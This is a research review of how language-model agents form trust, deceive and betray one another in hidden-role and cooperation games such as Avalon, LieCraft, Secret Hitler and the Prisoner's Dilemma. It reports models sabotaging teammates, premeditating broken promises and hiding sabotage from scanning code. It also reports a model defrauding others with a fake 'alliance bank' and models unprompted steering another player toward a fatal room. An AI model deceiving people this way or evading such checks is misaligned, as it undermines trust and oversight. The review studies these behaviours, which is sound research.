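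GPT-5 was innocent, but technical problems made it quiet on the first day, and the others grew wary. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so sure of GPT-5's guilt that it "found" the letters EGG in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents all went along with this and voted GPT-5 out unanimously, and GPT-5 apologized.

The agents' reasoning had at least two flaws. They had rolled new dice on the second day, so even if silence on the first day had been a sign of guilt, it would not have been evidence about GPT-5's new role. The agents carried a bad reputation over from one assignment of roles to the next, just as Avalon players might carry over a good one. The second flaw was that the unanimous vote added little to the case against GPT-5 if the other agents were only repeating DeepSeek's supposed discovery.

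Players who suspect clumsy agents also tend to miss the best saboteurs because, according to Tekofsky, the more capable models made fewer slips and tried harder to hide their sabotage. The agents had written programs to scan new code for egg-related words, and Claude Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg as a shape. Only Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in deceiving the others, each on its second try. The run shows why a mistake is better grounds for checking an agent's work than for excluding the agent. But it was a single informal run in which agents had unequal chances to be saboteurs, so it can't establish how often models confuse incompetence with betrayal.

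### Allies in Blood on the Clocktower

A developer who had Claude models play Blood on the Clocktower read through a few dozen of the games and found that loyal players did not come to rely on selected allies, even late in the game. Human players often settle on a few people they trust by the end. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, all well behind today's models. Each player could send private messages to any group of players, but cooperation rarely went beyond asking others to support a vote.

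The loyal players may have cooperated so little mainly because they lacked the habit of working with allies, rather than because they were suspicious. The traitors knew exactly who was on their side, and they barely cooperated either. The Demon, for example, learns three loyal characters that are not in the game and so are safe for traitors to impersonate. In the games the developer read, no Demon told its teammates about these characters until the developer added advice to do so, and even then the traitors did little beyond what the advice suggested. Limited memory may also have contributed, since each night the players condensed the day's events into notes and the program deleted the rest.

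The same players could be very trusting of what others told them. In one game Emily, whom a character ability had proved loyal, invented a rule about when an Investigator's information must be true. Three other loyal players repeated it as a reason to execute Susan. Susan happened to be the Demon, so the mistake did no harm. But the ability had proved only that Emily was loyal, and a loyal player can still be wrong about the rules.

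The loyal Opus 5.5 players in Patel's tournament came to trust the Demon more than any other player. This result does not establish whether more capable models are generally better at choosing whom to trust.

### Shared provider

Models may also favor others from the same company. In Murphy's Agent Island, seven models play under anonymous names. After five rounds of private talks, speeches and votes, two finalists remain, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy analyzed final votes from 999 games involving 49 models, using only games in which the finalists came from different companies.

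Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than models from other providers were (95 percent confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were also positive, but each was too uncertain to rule out no preference.

Since the names were anonymous, the voters may have recognized a familiar style. Alternatively, models from the same company could value the same qualities in a speech and write speeches that have them. Having another model rewrite every speech in a uniform style would help separate the effects of style from those of content, but it would not distinguish recognition from shared taste.

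Either way, this is a preference rather than trust as defined here, because an eliminated player risks nothing when it votes. The same preference would be risky in a game of Avalon between different models. Avalon assigns roles without regard to provider, so a loyal player who favored its own provider's models would be no more likely to end up with loyal partners, and a traitor from that provider could get onto the team more easily.

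## How often do language-model players betray, and when?

A "betrayal rate" can mean how often a model takes the traitor's role when it could refuse, how often it acts on that role when the program assigns it, or how often it succeeds as the traitor. The same model can rank very differently on these measures. In LieCraft, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the traitor's role less often than any other model, but succeeded most often when it did.

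### Choosing the traitor's role

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games of LieCraft, each with five models drawn from a pool of 12 released in 2024 and 2025. Players chose a role before each of three missions. Averaged over the game's ten settings, the 12 models chose to defect 28 percent of the time. The table gives the rates for six models and the settings in which each defected least and most.

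| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 0% (five settings) | 26% (criminal) |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 1% (insurance) | 43% (criminal) |
| o4-mini | 22% | 0% (acquisition) | 61% (finance) |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 4% (military) | 88% (fantasy) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47% | 0% (insurance) | 88% (policing, criminal) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 71% (hospital) | 87% (finance, fantasy) |

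Gemini 2.5 Flash usually defected whatever the setting. Most of the other models defected much more often in some settings than in others, even though the underlying rules were the same.

Across all 12 models, defection was more common in the finance setting (46 percent) than in the fantasy one (40 percent), and Gemma 3 27B defected in only 15 percent of fantasy missions. These results don't fit the idea that models defect mainly because betrayal seems harmless in a game, since defection should then be most common in the fantasy version, which is the most game-like. Qwen2.5's behavior does fit that explanation.

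Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically, but the evidence for Claude is thin. More than 90 percent of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal settings, and the moral roles in the criminal setting are reversed, since the cooperators are trying to complete a criminal job and defecting apparently means siding with undercover police.

### How assigned traitors play

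*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five-player Secret Hitler, where the program assigns three loyal roles, one ordinary traitor and Hitler. Each model played at least 100 games against four rule-based opponents. These opponents judged other players by their actions, such as the policies they enacted, and a language model wrote the opponents' chat messages.

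Every model won far more often as Hitler (80 to 97 percent of games) than as the ordinary traitor (24 to 59 percent). The two are teammates and win together, so the gap comes from what each role has to do. Hitler can win by being agreeable enough to get elected chancellor after three bad policies have passed, and companies train models to be agreeable. The ordinary traitor has to push those policies through and steer the votes.

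Bauer also scored the state of the game before and after each round in which a model was in government. As Hitler, four of the five models improved the loyal side's position on average, yet all of them won at least 79 percent of the time. A traitor can therefore win while doing little visible harm until the end, so counting harmful acts would not identify one.

To measure concealment, Bauer had another model read each traitor's messages and actions after every round and guess its role. The guesses improved as the game went on. Some improvement was unavoidable because evidence accumulates. Guesses of "unknown" also counted as successes for the traitor, which made concealment look better in the early rounds. But some traitors also gave themselves away. Models that reason at length before answering concealed their roles worst, because parts of their private reasoning occasionally appeared in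 the public chat. This happened most with Qwen 3 32B. In some cases the program cut off long reasoning before its end marker and then published it as speech, which is as much a fault in the set-up as a failure to deceive.

These leaks did the traitors little harm, because their opponents didn't base decisions on the chat. DeepSeek's R1 Distill 70B leaked its reasoning in at least one game and still won 97 percent of its games as Hitler. Opponents who used the chat would presumably have been harder to beat.

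Bauer also found that Llama 3.3 70B's win rate as the ordinary traitor fell from 55 to 32 percent when it was asked to write out its reasoning before each action. This drop could easily be chance, because a player is the ordinary traitor in only about one game in five, so 100 games per condition would include only about 20 in that role.

Games with language models averaged about 8 rounds, compared with 13 for experienced humans. Bauer attributes this partly to models approving governments too readily. Gemma 3 12B voted yes 95 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for humans. However, most of the human games had seven players, and the models faced rule-based opponents, so the two sets of games aren't closely matched.

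An assigned role can also change how a model talks without making it lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers in 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. In a further test, six models wrote speeches for the same moments in a game. They used more words of certainty when they were werewolves told to speak as villagers than when they were villagers. Five other models tried to tell werewolves from villagers by a single speech and were right 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers didn't check whether any statement was true. Werewolves know more than villagers and have different goals, so they may speak differently even when everything they say is accurate.

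### How often betrayal succeeds

In LieCraft, a traitor first needs enough harmful cards to be played during a mission, or the players to vote to end it early. The traitor then succeeds if the loyal players don't agree on accusing a traitor. A lone traitor needs three harmful cards over five rounds of play. Five loyal players making the best possible choices would still play that many in about 9 percent of missions because they choose from random cards, so a careful traitor can blame bad luck.

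The models succeeded in roughly 20 to 45 percent of the missions in which they defected, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate. But Claude's rate may rest on few missions, because it rarely defected. At the minimum of 30 games per setting and three choices per game, a 5 percent defection rate is only four or five defections per setting. Claude also chose when to defect, and may have picked missions that suited it.

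Successful traitors rarely needed to say anything false. Olson and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the traitors' deceptive speech and found that outright falsehoods made up at most 9 percent of it for any model. The traitors mostly steered other players' opinions or, when accused, shifted the blame.

Correct accusations score more when the traitor is harder to identify. With one traitor among the other four players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25, and declining to accuse earns 0.5. Random accusations would average about 0.06 points, and the models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7. If there had always been exactly one traitor and players had always accused someone, they would have been right 45 to 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The number of traitors varied, so these percentages are only rough estimates.

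In LieCraft, models that were better at identifying traitors also tended to be better traitors. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, report that reasoning models in earlier studies were often good at deceiving but poor at detecting deception. These findings are compatible because LieCraft compares models with one another, and a model can be better than its rivals at both skills while still being better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In Bauer's study, for instance, only the two reasoning models identified other players' roles more accurately than random guessing would, and only slightly (41 and 44 percent, against 37.5).

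Olson and colleagues tested versions of the open models that had been altered to stop them refusing requests. The altered models chose to defect more often but were worse at achieving their goals. The increase in defection was large for Gemma and DeepSeek and smaller for Qwen and Llama.

### Why traitors wait

A traitor who sabotages the first mission immediately gives loyal players evidence. A traitor who lets it succeed looks more loyal, but less so if traitors often do this.

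Suppose a loyal Avalon player goes on the first mission with one partner, who has a 1/2 chance of being loyal. A loyal partner always plays Success, and a traitor does so with probability q. If the mission succeeds, the probability that the partner is loyal becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

If traitors always sabotage the first mission, q is 0 and a success proves that the partner is loyal. If they never sabotage it, q is 1 and the probability that the partner is loyal stays at 1/2 after a success. That probability rises to 0.74 when q is 0.36 and to 0.57 when q is 0.75, so a leader who wants at least a 60 percent chance of loyalty would choose the same partner again in the first case but not in the second.

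These values of q are only illustrative. They are the shares of Ellawela's games in which traitors let early missions succeed, at low and at higher reasoning effort, rather than the probability that a given traitor plays Success on a given mission.

A player who is not on the team learns less from its success, because either member could be a patient traitor. If traitors decide independently, the probability that a given member is loyal rises to (1 + 2q)/(1 + 4q + q²), which is 0.67 when q is 0.36 and 0.55 when q is 0.75.

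Waiting to sabotage is risky for the traitors. They need three of the five missions to fail, so if the first two succeed, they must get a traitor onto each of the remaining three teams and sabotage every mission. If they fall short, they can still win by identifying Merlin, which reduces the risk of waiting.

The same delay makes betrayal rates hard to interpret, because a traitor who plans to sabotage the last three missions will have a betrayal rate of zero if it is measured after the first two.

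### Sacrificing a teammate

Besides letting an early mission succeed, traitors can make a larger sacrifice to gain trust that they exploit later. In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower tournament, the Demon did this by having a fellow traitor executed. That traitor had volunteered, so the players the Demon betrayed were the loyal ones, who relied on its supposed information while it killed them at night.

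The tournament also suggests that models have improved quickly at the game. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the Elo system, the stronger side's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92

so Astra should beat Opus 4.6 in about 92 percent of games. But this is a rating of wins, and a model can win by lying better as a traitor or by reasoning better as a loyal player. It doesn't tell us how often either model betrays.

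### When the rules require betrayal

So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, has four players who form alliances without hidden roles or fixed teams. To win, a player must betray an ally at some point. Counting betrayals would therefore reveal little about the players' preferences, but how they betray can still be informative.

In January 2026, a developer ran 162 games with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67 percent and Gemini 9 percent. In long games of about 54 turns, Gemini won 90 percent and GPT-OSS 10 percent. Gemini was the most effective betrayer because it often offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, then declared the bank closed. A test with only short games would have missed this strategy.

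The bank never appeared in 16 games between four copies of Gemini. The copies agreed to take turns instead, and each seat won about a quarter of the time. The developer interprets this as Gemini exploiting weak players and cooperating with equals. Alternatively, the copies may have found it easy to agree on a plan, or none may have been gullible enough to hand over its chips. One person who tried the game found that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who held what, so some of Gemini's victims may have been more confused than deceived.

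### Planned and impulsive betrayal

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that break their word already planned to do so when they gave it. The experiment has no teams or hidden roles. Five players play ten rounds of an economic game. In each round, every player privately writes down what it will announce and what it will do, then makes its announcement, and then acts. A broken announcement counts as premeditated if it differed from the action the player had privately planned.

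The three models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In the games where they broke their announcements most, more than 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where everybody loses unless one player volunteers to make a sacrifice. Only 4.5 percent of its breaches in that game were premeditated.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 percent of them in another, while Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent across games. Claude's rate also fell with experience in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. It broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6 percent in the second, after it had seen the results.

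A player can break an announcement without betraying anyone. When five copies of Llama played the Diner's Dilemma, they broke 98 percent of their announcements, mostly by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which saved the others money. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of theirs, but they did it by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. The Llama players averaged 2.99 points per round and the GPT players averaged 2.00.

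Mixed groups came closer to betrayal as defined here. When one Llama player was grouped with four Claude players, it tended to believe their promises to order cheaply, and ordered cheaply itself. It averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude players averaged 2.62.

The high rate of premeditation may partly be a product of the experiment. The planning prompt has the player state separately what it will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two could differ. The program then shows the model its plan before it makes its announcement and again before it acts. A model that merely follows its written plan will appear to have premeditated its betrayal, even if it would otherwise have decided at the last moment.

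In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could talk either freely or not at all. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. When the players shared goals, impulsive rounds of deception outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one, and the ratio was reversed when their goals conflicted.

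So premeditation also appears when no prompt asks for a plan, but in a different form. In 61 to 93 percent of the premeditated rounds, players withheld information and sent no deceptive messages. An experiment that makes every player announce something each round can't detect this. The two experiments also used different games and models, so the planning prompt may not explain all of the difference between their results.

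Players with shared goals sent a higher share of deceptive messages (29 percent) than players with conflicting goals (22 percent), who tended to stop talking and hoard resources. Players have no obvious reason to deceive someone who wants the same thing, so some of these messages may have been mistakes.

### What betrayal under instructions says about disposition

A high betrayal rate among models told to betray is very weak evidence that they would betray unprompted. Suppose models that would betray unprompted follow an instruction to betray 95 percent of the time, and other models follow it 90 percent of the time. Seeing a model follow the instruction once then multiplies the odds that it would betray unprompted by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

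A model's refusal to betray would be more informative than a betrayal, because the model would be resisting its prompt. But a low betrayal rate may also mean that the model is bad at the role or is waiting to betray.

Casey and colleagues' Four Bridges, a simpler experiment in which nobody is told to deceive, gives better evidence of a model's disposition to deceive. The informed player acted deceptively in 73 percent of 392 runs. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures count silence as deception, and Grok usually stayed silent. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to another player, in 90 and 82 percent of their runs respectively. Such a proposal is betrayal as defined here if the other player relies on it.

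Small changes to the prompt could shift even these rates. When Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying who, Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 100 to 18 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 90 to 0, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's behavior, and it still acted deceptively in 76 percent of runs. Most of the models seem to have responded more to the chance of being questioned than to the harm they might do.

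A model disposed to betray should do so in many settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes closest to this in LieCraft, where it defected at least 71 percent of the time in each of the game's ten settings. But LieCraft's scoring favors defectors, so Gemini may only have focused more on winning points than the other models did.

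## What happens to trust after a teammate fails or betrays?

After a betrayal, a player must decide whether to rely on the culprit again and whether to keep relying on everyone else. In a hidden-role game the first decision is usually easy, because an exposed traitor stays a traitor until the game ends, and forgiving it only gives it another chance to do harm. Recovery therefore means cooperating usefully with the other players again.

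Forgiving a teammate makes sense if the failure was innocent, as when two loyal officials in Secret Hitler draw only bad policies. It also makes sense when a new game begins, because the roles are dealt again and the last game's traitor is as likely to be loyal as anyone else.

The experiments below on recovery all use simpler games without hidden teams. But the rules of Avalon are enough to work out how a loyal player should respond to a betrayal.

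### After a failed Avalon mission

Suppose a loyal player in five-player Avalon goes on the first mission with one partner, and the mission fails. Only a traitor can play Fail, so the partner must be a traitor. That leaves one traitor among the other three players, so each of them is now loyal with probability 2/3, up from 1/2 before the mission. The next mission takes three people. If the betrayed player leads it and brings two of the other three players, chosen at random, the chance that both are loyal is 1/3, up from 1/6 before the first mission.

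The betrayal is therefore a reason to trust the other players more. Spillover suspicion, or distrust of teammates who did nothing wrong, would hurt the loyal side here. Having lost the first mission, the loyal players must win three of the remaining four, so they must win at least two with teams of three.

The other two loyal players learn less. If traitors always sabotage, a loyal player who wasn't on the mission can infer from a single Fail card that one traitor went and the other stayed behind, but the probability that each other player is a traitor is still 1/2. The betrayed player can accuse their partner, but the partner can accuse them back, and the players who stayed behind can't immediately tell who is lying.

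The outsider learns which combinations to avoid. Any team that includes both people from the failed mission must contain a traitor, and so must any team that includes both of the other two players who stayed behind. Picking one person from each pair gives a 1/4 chance that both are loyal, compared with 1/6 for a random pair before the mission.

Recovery in Avalon therefore depends heavily on the players outside the failed team. A team of three normally needs all three loyal players to succeed, so these outsiders must eventually rely on the betrayed player, who at first looks exactly as guilty as the culprit.

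### Recovery after an error

Chen ran the most detailed experiment on recovery of trust, which also produced the earlier finding that models check a reliable teammate less often. The failing teammate makes errors but has no hostile role, so the results concern recovery after error, not betrayal.

Four agents must give a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows one part, which is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the program eliminates an agent at random. Agents who escape score the coins they have left, and those who die score nothing.

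Three of the agents are copies of one model. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes it right in some games and wrong in others. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong, but they can infer an error if someone checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies. A death shows that some part of the password was wrong, but not always which part.

Chen tested six models. To find out how much each one checks a stranger, the experiment included copies that remembered nothing from earlier games, with at least 50 games per model. In the other conditions the agents did remember. D was right throughout in one of them, which had five runs per model. In the rest, which had ten runs of 11 games each, D failed on one of five schedules:

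- once, in game 1
- twice in a row at the start, in games 1 and 2
- three times in a row at the start, in games 1 to 3
- twice in a row in mid-run, in games 4 and 5
- twice with a gap, in games 1 and 5

The table shows the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which D was wrong. The trust discount is the drop in checks from the no-memory level to the level with a reliable D, and the last column gives the share of that discount that remained after one early failure. For Opus, the share is (4.86 − 2.11) / (4.86 − 1.33), or 0.78.

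| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 | Share of discount kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | – |

The discount for the last two models was too small for the share kept to mean much. Chen is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4-mini formed any trust, describing its drop in checks as small but statistically significant in the main text and as not significant in the appendix.

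After teammate D failed once early on and then was reliable for ten games, Gemini 3.1 Pro still checked as much as if it had no memory of D. Sonnet checked no more than it did when D had never failed. The averages show no suppression of Sonnet's trust, although Chen describes it as partly suppressed.

These shares probably overstate recovery a little. The averages for a reliable D include the first game, when the agents have no record to go on and presumably check a lot, but the averages for a D that failed in the first game leave that game out.

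Complete recovery isn't necessarily the right standard, either. A simple estimate of the chance that D fails next time is its number of failures plus one, divided by the number of games plus two. After 11 games, this gives 1/13 (about 8 percent) if D has never failed and 2/13 (about 15 percent) if it has failed once. An agent that kept checking D slightly more often after one failure would therefore be responding sensibly to the evidence.

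Chen also found that the extra checking decreased over the later games, but that most models did not return to their lowest level of checking within the 11 games. Trust took longer to recover after a failure than it had taken to form with a reliable D.

### Suspicion of the culprit and of the team

Chen measured the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle to see whom the agents suspected. One early failure raised this share from 7 percent in the no-memory copies to 48 percent for GPT-5.1, and from 3 to 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It stayed at about 24 or 25 percent for Opus and Sonnet. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro concentrate their checks on the culprit, while Opus and Sonnet re-check the whole team.

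That conclusion depends on using the no-memory copies as the comparison. Spillover suspicion is distrust that somebody else's failure causes, so the better comparison is with the same model when D never failed. Multiplying the number of checks by D's share gives the approximate change for D and for everyone else:

- GPT-5.1 made 0.50 more checks of D per game and 0.26 more of the others.
- Opus made 0.36 more of D and 0.42 more of the others.
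- Gemini Pro made 0.76 more of D and 1.37 more of the others.
- Sonnet's checks hardly changed, either of D or of the others.

On this measure, GPT-5.1 still directs most of its new suspicion at the culprit, and Opus still spreads it to other players. But Gemini Pro has the most spillover of the four models, and Sonnet has none after a single early failure.

Some of the spillover may be reasonable. When a volunteer dies and nobody has checked the individual answers, any of the four parts could have been wrong, so an agent has reason to check teammates who turn out to be innocent. Similarly, an outsider in Avalon has reason to suspect both members of a failed team.

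### One failure or several

In Chen's full results, which cover only Opus and Sonnet, both models aimed more of their checks at D when D's failures came close together. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D, compared with 24 percent when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 percent. These results support only a narrower version of Chen's claim that failures close together sustain suspicion far longer than the same number spread apart.

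The timing of the second failure changed whom these models checked, but barely changed the total number of checks. Opus made 2.23 per game after the adjacent failures and 2.27 after the separated ones, and Sonnet made 2.13 and 2.11. Chen warns that a burst of failures could make a system waste effort on excessive checks. Opus checked more after two adjacent early failures than with a reliable D, but no more than after two separated ones, and Sonnet's total did not rise in either case.

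Opus also broke the pattern when the adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5. It aimed 27 percent of its checks at D, less than when the failures were separated. Sonnet aimed 39 percent of its checks at D, which fits the pattern.

Chen suggests that agents store trust as a brief narrative about each teammate, which would make two failures in a row easier to summarize as "D is unreliable" than two isolated ones. This explanation is plausible because the agents rewrite a running summary after each game, but the experiment didn't test it by changing the summaries.

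The mid-run failures are the closest this experiment comes to a patient traitor, because D builds up a good record before failing. These failures broke trust that had already formed. Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D was always right, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

Models differed in whether a good record before the failures reduced their suspicion of D. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 percent of its checks at D if the failures had come mid-run and 55 percent if they had come at the start. The pattern was reversed for GPT-5.1 (92 and 82 percent) and Gemini Pro (43 and 21 percent), which seem to have been more suspicious when D failed after a good start. These differences are only suggestive, because there were ten runs per schedule and few checks in late games.

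### What the failures cost

GPT-5.1 scored highest under every schedule. It averaged 3.80 of a possible 4 coins when D was always right and 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, averaging between 0.69 and 1.17 coins. It checked constantly and seldom volunteered. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99 percent of its deaths.

The models in between, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet, changed places after two adjacent early failures. When D was reliable, Gemini Pro had 3.79 coins, nearly matching GPT-5.1, and Sonnet had 3.08. After the two failures, Gemini Pro had 1.92 and Sonnet had 2.71. Gemini Pro was still slightly ahead after the mid-run failures, with 2.57 coins to Sonnet's 2.40, although Chen reports that Sonnet overtakes it whenever failures cluster or repeat.

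A lower score doesn't necessarily mean poor recovery, because D's wrong answers can kill a volunteer no matter what the others do in later games. The scores also come from a game in which waiting can be fatal and D is nearly always right after its failures, both of which favor agents who start trusting again.

### Why recovery after betrayal may be different

Research on people's trust in robots suggests that the perceived cause of a failure affects how well trust recovers. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarizes two experiments. In one, an apology helped repair trust when people thought a robot's error came from a lack of competence. In the other, a navigation task, trust recovered best when the failure was attributed to outside factors and worst when it was attributed to the robot's lack of integrity.

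According to the studies reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a robot's apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as its violations accumulate. A robot that breaks a promise also loses more trust than one that tried a simpler repair.

These findings are about people judging robots, and language models judging one another may respond differently. But any player has a reason to treat errors and betrayals differently. Good conduct after an error is evidence that the problem has gone away, while a teammate who behaves well after a betrayal may be doing so to set up another one.

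Suppose a teammate is either careful and right 95 percent of the time, or careless and right 60 percent of the time. Five correct answers in a row multiply the odds that the teammate is careful by (0.95/0.60)⁵, or about 10. Now suppose the teammate is either loyal or a traitor who will behave perfectly until the last mission. Five good results before then leave the odds of loyalty unchanged, because both kinds of teammate would produce them.

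A model that recovers well in Chen's game has learned to give a teammate credit for later successes. In Avalon, the same habit would help a traitor who cooperates for a while to win trust. A model's recovery after a teammate's error may therefore be a poor predictor of its recovery after a betrayal.

### Apologies and compensation

Some experiments come closer to betrayal by having one player exploit another's cooperation. They often use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In any one round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The game has no hidden roles, and a player who defects in one round can cooperate in the next.

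Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, used this game to study what follows an apology. They paired two copies of the same model and told them how the previous round had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologize and gave a reason. If it apologized, it also wrote a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose whether to cooperate. The main experiment covered 8,160 exchanges.

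The most relevant cases are those where one player defected while the other cooperated. Their next choices show whether the defector changed its behavior and whether the cooperator was willing to risk cooperating again.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologized after such a defection, and then cooperated 96 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. The wronged player cooperated less often, 66 percent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 46 percent for Gemini. When Mistral Large 3 apologized, it cooperated only 48 percent of the time, and the wronged player cooperated 21 percent of the time.

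Claude Opus 4.8 apologized less consistently, so cooperation can be compared with and without an apology. When Claude apologized, it cooperated 73 percent of the time and the wronged player cooperated 76 percent of the time. When it didn't, the rates were 41 and 46 percent. The apology may not have caused the difference. In most exchanges, the researchers also told the players about an earlier round, and Claude apologized about 70 percent of the time if both players had apologized in that round, compared with 23 percent if only the culprit had. Hearing that both had apologized could itself have encouraged the players to cooperate.

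In a second experiment, with 480 exchanges, a player who apologized could also take over some of the other's penalty points. The wronged player had 10 points and the culprit none, so a transfer of 5 would split them evenly. The results after a one-sided defection varied widely:

- GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 cases, and both players cooperated every time.
- Gemini paid in 8 of 30. The wronged player cooperated in all 8, but in only 4 of the 22 cases without compensation.
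- Claude paid in 14 of 30. Both players cooperated in 3 of those, and in 9 of the 16 cases without compensation.
- Mistral paid in all 30. The wronged player cooperated once.

For Gemini, compensation seems to distinguish successful repairs from failed ones, but there are only 8 cases, and the culprits chose when to offer it. For Claude, compensation is associated with failed repairs. These results don't consistently show that compensation works better than words alone, although in principle it should be more convincing when the culprit gives something up.

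Some of the failed repairs look like confusion. The prompts labeled defecting Option A and cooperating Option B, but Claude sometimes proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing Option A. Mistral did the same in the second experiment when it had been the victim. In all 30 such cases, it apologized, encouraged both players to choose Option A, and then chose it. A player who goes by the tone of that message will expect Mistral to cooperate, even though Mistral has named the option it will choose.

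The design also limits what these results show about betrayal. The researchers assigned the earlier defection, so the defecting player was apologizing for something it had not chosen to do. Each exchange ended after one more choice, so the results don't show whether renewed cooperation would have lasted. Both players were also copies of one model, so a low rate of forgiveness could reflect the model's correct expectation that its copy would defect.

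A player can also make amends through its actions alone. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini played a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. If each firm considers only its own profit, both produce 5 units, but they earn more if both produce 3.75.

The two firms had settled on an output of 3.75 each when the researchers made Gemini's rival produce 5.625 in round 6. Gemini raised its own output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, less than its cooperative share, and Gemini went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe the cut as an apology that restored cooperation. This is a single illustrative run, but it shows that a model can forgive quickly when the culprit gives something up and has a continuing reason to cooperate, which an exposed traitor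 in Avalon does not have.

### Messages as repair and as cover

In the apology experiment, both players knew who had defected. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) made the defector's intention uncertain, as it often is in a hidden-role game. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program reversed each choice with probability 0.1, so a defection could be deliberate or accidental. In some games, the players could also send each other a short message every round.

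Each player had a private instruction to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. After both players had defected, a neutral player returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time without messages (confidence interval 5 to 14 percent) and 22 percent of the time with them (18 to 27 percent). In one game without messages, two neutral players kept retaliating against each other's previous moves until both gave up on cooperation. In a similar game with messages, one player said it was defecting this round but hoped to cooperate afterward, and both soon returned to cooperation.

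Messages helped because neutral players mostly meant what they wrote. They broke about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive players broke 84 percent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move. The reduction was 0.49 bits for a neutral player's message and 0.02 bits for a deceptive player's, where 1 bit would settle an evenly balanced choice between cooperating and defecting.

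In the two-player game, a deceptive player averaged 1.69 points per round against a neutral partner, less than the 2.33 a neutral player averaged against another neutral player. Once a victim noticed the broken promises, it could stop cooperating with the deceptive player.

The result was different in a four-player game where players shared a supply of apples. Each round, a player could harvest apples or clean up pollution. Cleaning earned nothing, but the apples stopped growing if players cleaned too little. Players could not stop each other from harvesting.

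Without messages, a lone deceptive player among three neutral ones averaged 3.92 apples per round, compared with 2.03 for each of the others. With messages, it averaged 7.87 and the others 1.21 each, although the group as a whole collected more apples. The others also cleaned more. Deceptive players had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested.

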